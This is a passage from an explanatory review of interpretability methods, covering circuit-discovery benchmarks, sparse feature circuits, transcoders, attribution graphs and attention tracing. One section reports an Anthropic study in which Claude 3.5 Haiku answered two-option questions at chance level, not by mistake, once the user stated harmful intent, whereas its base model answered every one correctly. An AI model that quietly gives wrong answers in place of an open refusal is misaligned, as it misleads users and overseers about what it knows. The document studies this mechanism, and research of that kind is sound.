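| Node patching estimate with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

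A random ranking scores close to a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25, the values expected if circuits with up to half the edges were useless. EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average on both scores. Its lead over plain EAP is clear for IOI on Qwen-2.5 but disappears in several other columns. The larger models have no scores for exact patching, which took too long, or for UGS, which needed too much memory.

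Exact patching can do worse than a method that approximates it, as it did on hypernymy in GPT-2 small. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching to save time. Exact patching also scores each edge while all the others are clean, whereas testing a 1% circuit corrupts almost all edges. EAP-IG's blended inputs are closer to the test conditions, which might explain some of its advantage.

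The benchmark includes a small transformer trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so the edges each method finds can also be compared with the correct ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing should give about 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 from random edge scores, while EAP scored 0.73 and the activation version of EAP-IG scored 0.81. UGS tests edges jointly, but it scored 0.74 on this test and came well behind EAP-IG on multiple choice.

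Circuits made of nodes score badly partly because the benchmark measures size in edges, and keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 of them (396 to the inputs of later heads, 12 to MLPs and one to the output). That is 1.26% of the graph's 32,491 edges, more than a 1% circuit can contain. Mueller and colleagues therefore split each node's output vector into its entries and count each entry as a fraction of the node's edges. Even so, a node circuit can't drop the useless connections of a useful component, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it picked the right components.

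The rankings also depend on the replacement values. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP's CMD is 0.03 when it computes scores with values from corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it uses averages. The gap is partly due to the benchmark's final test, which also uses corrupted prompts. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these results, and three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

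Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are selected. They found that some scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Across ten samples, 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 were positive in some samples and negative in others. To address this, they used bootstrapping. They drew prompts from the dataset with replacement and recomputed the scores, repeating this ten times. They kept an edge only if the 95% confidence interval for its average score lay entirely on one side of zero.

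They also replaced greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the best set of yes-or-no choices under given constraints. It maximises the total score of the selected edges, subject to a limit on their number. Every node in the circuit except the input and output must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

Bootstrapping alone raised CPR on all six model-task pairs in the validation data. But it made CMD much worse in some cases, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 for IOI on Qwen-2.5. The team therefore combined integer programming with the reserved share of positive edges for CMD, and with bootstrapping for CPR. On the public test set, each combination beat greedy search in four of six cases, mostly by small margins. For example, CMD for IOI on GPT-2 fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

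Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are the weak point. Maximizing the total is of limited use if the individual scores don't reflect how much each edge matters.

The best entry from Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a run of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the hidden test set, it reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG and 2.39 for exact patching. On Qwen-2.5 it scored 1.88, compared with 1.73 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues consider such combinations promising, although Mondorf and colleagues submitted scores only for the two smallest models.

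The third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025, *IPE*), scored whole paths from input to output. Their search starts at the output and extends a path backwards only while its effect stays above a threshold. An edge's final score is the sum of the scores of all the paths that use it. This worked well for IOI on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, but less well on Qwen-2.5, where the CMD was 0.57. They suspect that the search found too few edges in the deeper model, which has many more paths to explore.

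The benchmark's leaderboard is still open to new entries. EAP-IG remains a common starting point for everyday use. Seth and colleagues' 2026 toolkit includes thirteen discovery methods, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default because it is fast, runs on models with billions of parameters, and gives similar circuits when the prompts are resampled.

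## How does tracing work when the nodes are learned features?

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs shows where a computation takes place, but these nodes are coarse because each does many unrelated jobs. For example, the MLP in layer 10 of GPT-2 small helps with the Greater-Than task, but it also processes every token of every other text. Neurons are smaller, yet many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives superposition as a likely reason. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to find these concepts, which they call features, and use them as nodes.

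### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

where v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is on this input, b is a constant vector, and ε is the error that remains. Training keeps ε small and penalises the total activation, so only a few features are active at once. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in each layer of Pythia-70m. The error made up 1–15% of the variance.

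The error term ε makes the equation exact, so features and errors can replace the original vector in the computational graph. Marks and colleagues scored them with integrated gradients, much as EAP-IG scores the edges between heads. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. This comparison is biased towards features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance.

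One of their circuits handles prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause, and the model uses them to move the number information to the end of the clause. This circuit has 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but its faithfulness is only 0.21.

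Features also allow targeted edits. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. Its accuracy on balanced data was 61.9%, and rose to 88.5% after a person removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the task.

### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

Autoencoders describe the vectors before and after an MLP but leave the MLP itself in place. A feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and the strength of this connection changes with the prompt. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoid the problem with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to compute the MLP's output from its input x:

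z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The training loss is the squared difference from the MLP's true output plus a penalty on the total activation. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. An earlier feature i then contributes the following amount to the input of a later feature j at the same token:

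z_i × (decoder_i · encoder_j)

Only z_i depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed after training, so a researcher can look up what tends to activate a feature without running the model. The same calculation works for token embeddings. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

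To test the method without bias, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify a feature from its connections before reading any text that activated it. The feature's inputs included features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

### The cross-layer transcoder

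With a separate transcoder for each layer, many similar features can appear one after another. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give the example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens such chains by letting a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

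a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec(k→l) a(k)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(l) is the reconstruction of the MLP output y(l). JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The training loss again has two parts, one for accuracy and one for sparsity:

Σ_l ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i(l))

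The vector d_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and the researcher chooses λ and c. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore limits how many features are active more than how active they are.

On the Copenhagen analogy, the average path from the tokens to the output has a length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths make the CLT graph easier to read, but it can omit real steps. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the model really works this way, the CLT graph leaves out that reinforcement.

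Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. The research model's largest CLT had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A Haiku CLT with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Training takes a lot of compute. They estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

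Reconstruction is still far from complete. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Their method allows 360 active features per token and learns how to share them among the layers. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, so layer 16 received 14.4 features on average and the last layer only 0.9. The method left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version that used 452 features per token. It is also uncertain how much of the model's own structure transcoders recover. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features match single neurons and that the others vary more between training runs.

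### A replacement model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions and call the result the replacement model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors build up, because each layer's features are computed from a residual stream that earlier errors have changed.

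For a single prompt, a *local* replacement model removes the mismatch:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, normalisation scales, and MLP inputs and outputs.
2. Use the CLT to compute the active features and reconstruct each MLP output.
3. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the true output and the reconstruction as a constant error term.
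4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their stored values.

The result has exactly the same logits as the original model by construction, because the error terms add back whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are right, since it would hold even if the CLT were useless.

These steps make the model linear between features. The input to each feature becomes a weighted sum of earlier activations, and the only nonlinear step left is the feature's own threshold. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attends where it does.

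### Nodes and edges of an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model computes its output on one prompt. It has four types of node:

- *Token embeddings*, one for each token of the prompt.
- *Features*, one for each feature active at a given position.
- *Errors*, one for each layer and position.
- *Output logits*, for the likely next tokens.

Edges run from embeddings, features and errors to features and logits. Errors have no incoming edges, because the method doesn't explain where they come from. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

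A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source. The virtual weight w(s → t) adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, including routes through the frozen attention heads.

For example, suppose two features and an error node feed into a target feature. The first source has an activation of 2.0 and a virtual weight of 1.5, the second has an activation of 0.5 and a virtual weight of −1.0, and the error contributes 0.2. The target's preactivation, its value before JumpReLU, is

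2.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−1.0) + 0.2 = 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.7

If the target's threshold is 1, a sum of 2.7 makes it active. Without the first source, the sum would be −0.3 and the target would be inactive. Without the second, the sum would be 3.2.

One backward pass from a target gives the weights of all its incoming edges, and these weights are exact for the local replacement model. Each target needs its own pass, whereas EAP needs only one for the whole graph but estimates each edge's effect on a single metric. To limit the number of passes, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features.

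The method needs no corrupted prompt because each edge measures how much its source contributes compared with when that source is inactive. As with information flow routes, the graph therefore includes features that matter for any similar prompt. Graphs for arithmetic prompts, for instance, contain features that represent "this is a math problem".

Anthropic announced an open-source library for the method in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *circuit-tracer* and report that it handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. A user supplies a prompt and a model with trained transcoders, and the library computes and displays the graph. Users can also run the same tools on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

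### How the 18-layer model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The model's vocabulary has a single token for "DAG", so it has to combine the three letters before it outputs any of them.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote tokens with the word's first letter in the right place, such as "D" in first position or "A" in second. These activate features that promote "DAG", and some paths first pass through features for tokens starting with "DA". Other features, which respond to text inside an acronym or to an "N" at the start of one, also raise the logit of "DAG".

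Three of the features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. Only its first letter matters here, so the researchers merged the three into one box, or supernode. When they reversed the activations of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features, the features for "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted. The word "National" had little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show.

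### Pruning by total influence

With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, counting direct and indirect effects. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of these normalised weights, the influence of every node on every other is

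B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two, and so on. If the graph has several output logits, their probabilities determine how much each counts.

Suppose the output receives 3 from feature F and −1 from feature G, and F receives 2 from G and 2 from a token. If we normalise the absolute values, F supplies 0.75 of the output's input and G supplies 0.25, while G supplies 0.5 of F's input. G's influence on the output is then 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 through F, for a total of 0.625.

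G's net effect is +0.5, much smaller than this suggests. It contributes −1 directly and, because it supplies half of F's input, +1.5 through F. Absolute values prevent these effects from cancelling, so pruning keeps nodes with large effects even if their net effect on the output is small.

By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The 20% refers to influence within the graph. It is not a faithfulness score, because nobody has ablated the rest of the model and measured the output.

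### How much of the graph runs through features

Error nodes can contain anything, so a graph explains little if most of the influence comes from them. Two scores measure this, as defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). *Completeness* is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, weighted towards more influential nodes. *Replacement* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens through features alone.

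Replacement is the stricter score because errors add up along a path. Suppose the output and four features form a chain, and each of these five nodes gets 10% of its input from an error. Completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Shorter paths have fewer nodes where errors can enter, which may be why CLTs improve replacement more than completeness. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but replacement of 0.61 and 0.37, respectively.

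Both scores can also measure how much is lost by pruning, if the removed nodes count as errors. The table gives the scores for one acronym prompt at four pruning thresholds.

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

More recent CLTs have reached higher scores on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Ameisen and colleagues used different models and prompts, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much the training has improved.

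A good average score does not guarantee a useful graph for every prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal but not what had activated them. Scrambled text is probably unlike most of the CLT's training data, but a safety researcher might most want to trace prompts like this one.

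Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. If the model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar person, this is partly because the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default. To find them, the researchers compared this graph with one for a similar prompt on which those features were active.

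### Weights that hold across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but part of each edge is the same for every prompt. When one feature affects another directly through the residual stream, this fixed part is the virtual weight between them, which is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vectors, summed over the layers in between, and the second feature's encoder vector. A table of these weights could in principle describe how features interact in general, except through attention.

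The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and many pairs have sizeable virtual weights by accident. A large weight between two features may have no effect if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to apparently unrelated features.

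They reduced the problem by weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together:

V(s, t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

V is the virtual weight, and E is an average over a large body of text. With this measure, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But it can rank a tiny weight highly just because two features are often active together. It also misses inhibition, since a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as the feature it suppresses.

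*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) suggests that reading a model from its weights may depend on whether interference can be ignored. In a follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder plus an error term and wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

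They measured each weight in two ways. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. *Effectiveness* estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is taken over tokens with the model's output probabilities p. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5, the score on that prompt is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the token's probability is 0.001, the score is about 0.0005. A large weight can therefore have little effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have made very unlikely.

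The researchers found a clear example in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". On the direct path from "IN" to the logits, the largest virtual weight promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and it was harmful whenever it had any effect. The path doesn't pass through a transcoder, so poorly learned features can't be the cause of the misleading weight.

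Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so size alone did not identify interference. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, while removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats.

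The remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, but Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a shorter description would need different units, such as groups of tokens that share a language or part of speech.

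## How can a trace explain where attention looks?

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows which features a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the resulting circuit may cover only part of the model's mechanism, because the trained features replace only the MLPs.

For some behaviours, an attribution graph leaves out the main step. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". Its attribution graph has a direct edge from "B" features on the option's letter to the logit for "B", which shows that the model copied the letter but not how it picked B over A and C.

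### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

If W_QK stands for the product W_Qᵀ W_K, a head's attention score for positions *i* and *j* is

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either stream when the other is held fixed. If both streams are sums, the score therefore multiplies out into one term for each pair of parts. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which gives each stream as a sum of features plus a remainder r (a constant and an error). The score becomes

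score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (v_mᵀ W_QK v_n) + terms containing r_i or r_j

where a_m and b_n are the activations of features m and n at the query and key positions, and v_m and v_n are their directions. The terms add up exactly to the score, and a researcher sorts them by size and reads the labels of the largest pairs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used such pairs to explain individual attention scores.

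One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". Haiku completes it with "Sue", and two features matter on each of the query and key sides. The numbers in the table below are invented. Activations are in brackets, and each cell is the product of the two features' activations and their interaction strength.

| Query feature | Key feature "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
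|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 |

The score is 4.9, and nearly all of it comes from the two matching pairs. Kamath and colleagues also found strong matching pairs and weak cross terms in the real model, so the heads combine two independent reasons for attending to "Sue".

Removing "Mary" from the query side lowers the score to 1.7. The effect on the attention weight depends on the scores of the other positions. If the only other position has a score of 2 that doesn't involve this feature, the weight on "Sue" falls from 0.95 to 0.43. Query-key attribution explains the scores but not how each weight depends on the other positions' scores, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look by hand for the features that stop a head from attending to other tokens.

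They also needed to know which heads to examine. An edge between two distant features can pass through far too many chains of heads to list. Placing features at every layer solves this, because an edge between adjacent layers can pass through only one head at a time. A head's contribution to the edge from feature s at position j to feature t at position i, which they call its head loading, is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) A(i, j)

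The drawback is that these features come from autoencoders, so the graph loses the linear effects through MLPs that transcoders provide.

### How the model picks an option

On the World War II question, a fairly small set of heads carries the "B". Their attention scores come from "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interact with both the constant part of the query and query features for answering a multiple-choice question, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model is answering a multiple-choice question. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, which changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully trace what activates those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

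Sometimes it matters which heads carry an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both graphs, generic noun features and "banana" features feed the features that lead to the answer, so they don't explain why the answers differ. The head loadings explain the difference, because one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another group does when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that.

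Self-repair complicates these tests, as it does patching. To stop the model repeating "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that later heads were compensating.

### Why a model gives a wrong answer it could have got right

A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used query-key attribution to study a behaviour of more concern to safety researchers. Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-option test correctly. When each question followed a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, Haiku answered 62 correctly (48.1%), about what guessing would give.

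The researchers considered three explanations and rejected the first two. The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct, but the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The second was that the heads select the right option and a later layer reverses the choice, but the heads themselves often attended to the wrong option.

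The remaining explanation was interference with attention. The researchers found a query-side feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active on ordinary text when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacts negatively with key-side features that respond to harmful phrases, which lowers the attention score. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature's interaction with "correct answer" features was negligible, so the heads' usual preference for correct answers remains, but the negative interaction now competes with it.

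Suppressing "refuse and redirect" alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The evidence for the key side is weaker. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably improve accuracy, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. One possible reason is that the model spreads harm detection over many features and layers. The autoencoder-style features may also miss part of it, since error terms interacted with the refusal feature.

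The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. Anthropic leaves open whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

### What the same heads do on other text

The name "answer-selecting head" describes what a head does on multiple-choice prompts, which are a tiny share of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for viewing a head's attention across a broad sample of text. They conclude that a head's overall behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

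The texts that most strongly activated one answer-selecting head in Haiku included no multiple-choice questions. In these texts, the head attended to whatever content the model had marked as relevant to the next words, such as the evidence for a sentiment label or a speaker in a dialogue. The features involved are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that these are all examples of one general behaviour, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test against every example.

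Another head has three unrelated jobs. Earlier work showed that it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in "1776", because the model splits both into two tokens. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the feature pairs had suggested that it would match "1" with any three-digit ending. A rule inferred from a correct attribution on one prompt may therefore fail on others.

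Feature pairs can explain attention that makes no sense from the tokens alone. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a third head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest pair matched an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature that an earlier head had written at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. In constructed sentences, such as one that placed five cities in a country when only four belonged there, 98% of the time the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This preference for the odd one out was much harder to recognise in ordinary text.

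### Tracing attention without trained features

The features in these studies come from a separately trained network, and its errors hide part of the computation. ACC++, the method of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, takes its units from the head's own weights instead. It improves on an earlier method by Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. A singular value decomposition rewrites the query-key matrix as a sum of paired directions:

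W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

Each query direction u_k now interacts with only one key direction v_k, so there are no cross terms. Because x_i is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, each component contributes a separate piece along each direction. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, 144 components and 64 directions give 9,216 candidate pieces, which Franco and colleagues call signals. The algorithm then works as follows:

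1. Start with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, and choose a head among them and a pair of positions that it connects.
2. Estimate each signal's contribution to the attention weight with integrated gradients.
3. Remove signals, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Keep the removed signals as edges.
4. Do this on the query side and the key side, then repeat for the heads that the signals came from.

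The trace takes one forward pass and needs no corrupted prompt. It measures a signal's effect on the attention weight instead of the score, because a signal that adds 2 to every position's score leaves the attention weights unchanged after softmax. The earlier method used a linear approximation and kept many unnecessary signals. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, ACC++ reduced the average graph from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

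Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal based on the texts where it was strongest, and a judge model tried to use the description to pick those texts out from random ones. The judge did significantly better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, and beating chance is a weak test of an explanation. ACC++ also can't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which is what attribution graphs do best.

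Since each prompt gets its own trace, the researchers could group IOI circuits by how many signals they share. Their prompts used 15 sentence wordings and both orders of the names. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two families, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits fell into more and smaller families, which corresponded to the wording.

GPT-2 small uses the same name mover, head 9 in layer 9, whether the indirect object comes first or second, but the head receives different signals in the two cases. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". If the indirect object comes first, that signal doesn't apply, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. A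 circuit drawn with whole heads would show the same name mover in both cases, but not the difference in the signals it receives.

The multilingual model mGPT showed a similar pattern on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance was 0.88, but this is based on only six language pairs.

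### Replacing attention itself

A more ambitious approach is to train a substitute for attention made of simpler parts, as transcoders are for MLPs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts at Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*. They first trained a layer with many more heads to imitate the original. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't get the training to work well.

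Their multi-token transcoders did better. Each feature moves information using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, they needed about two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which suggests that the model spreads single attention behaviours over several heads. But these transcoders take the original attention patterns as given, so they can't explain those patterns. The researchers also tried a third method, rebuilding the patterns from matched query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reduction in error, and adding more barely reduced it further.

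Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learns new attention patterns as well as new outputs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined it with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer. This produced a clear graph of induction, though the model was too small to show much else. In February 2026, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* project announced "complete replacement models", which extend this combination to larger models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention features appear as nodes beside the MLP features, and each attention feature has a list of the query and key features that determine where it attends.

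Luger and colleagues point out that multi-token transcoders and Lorsa share a weakness. Each learned feature can write in only one direction, but a head that copies any token has to write in many. Both methods must therefore split the head's copying across many features, and the query-key side of each feature can still be as hard to interpret as that of an ordinary head.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) divides GPT-2's attention differently. One pair of transcoders learns query features and key features that together reproduce the attention patterns, another transcoder replaces the values, and a third type replaces the MLPs. About 10–20 query or key features are active per token. With 15 on each side, an attention score would split into 225 query-key feature pairs, few enough to list.

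Researchers can also simplify the model's own attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections had no effect. Across ten attribution graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the influence that passes through attention. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach the same answers in another way.

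## Can a model's own neurons serve as the nodes?

Transcoders and similar substitutes are trained to imitate parts of a model, but they may compute their outputs differently. An MLP's neurons are part of the model itself, so a graph that uses them as nodes needs no extra training and no error terms for the MLPs. Neurons would be the obvious choice if people could tell what they do.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

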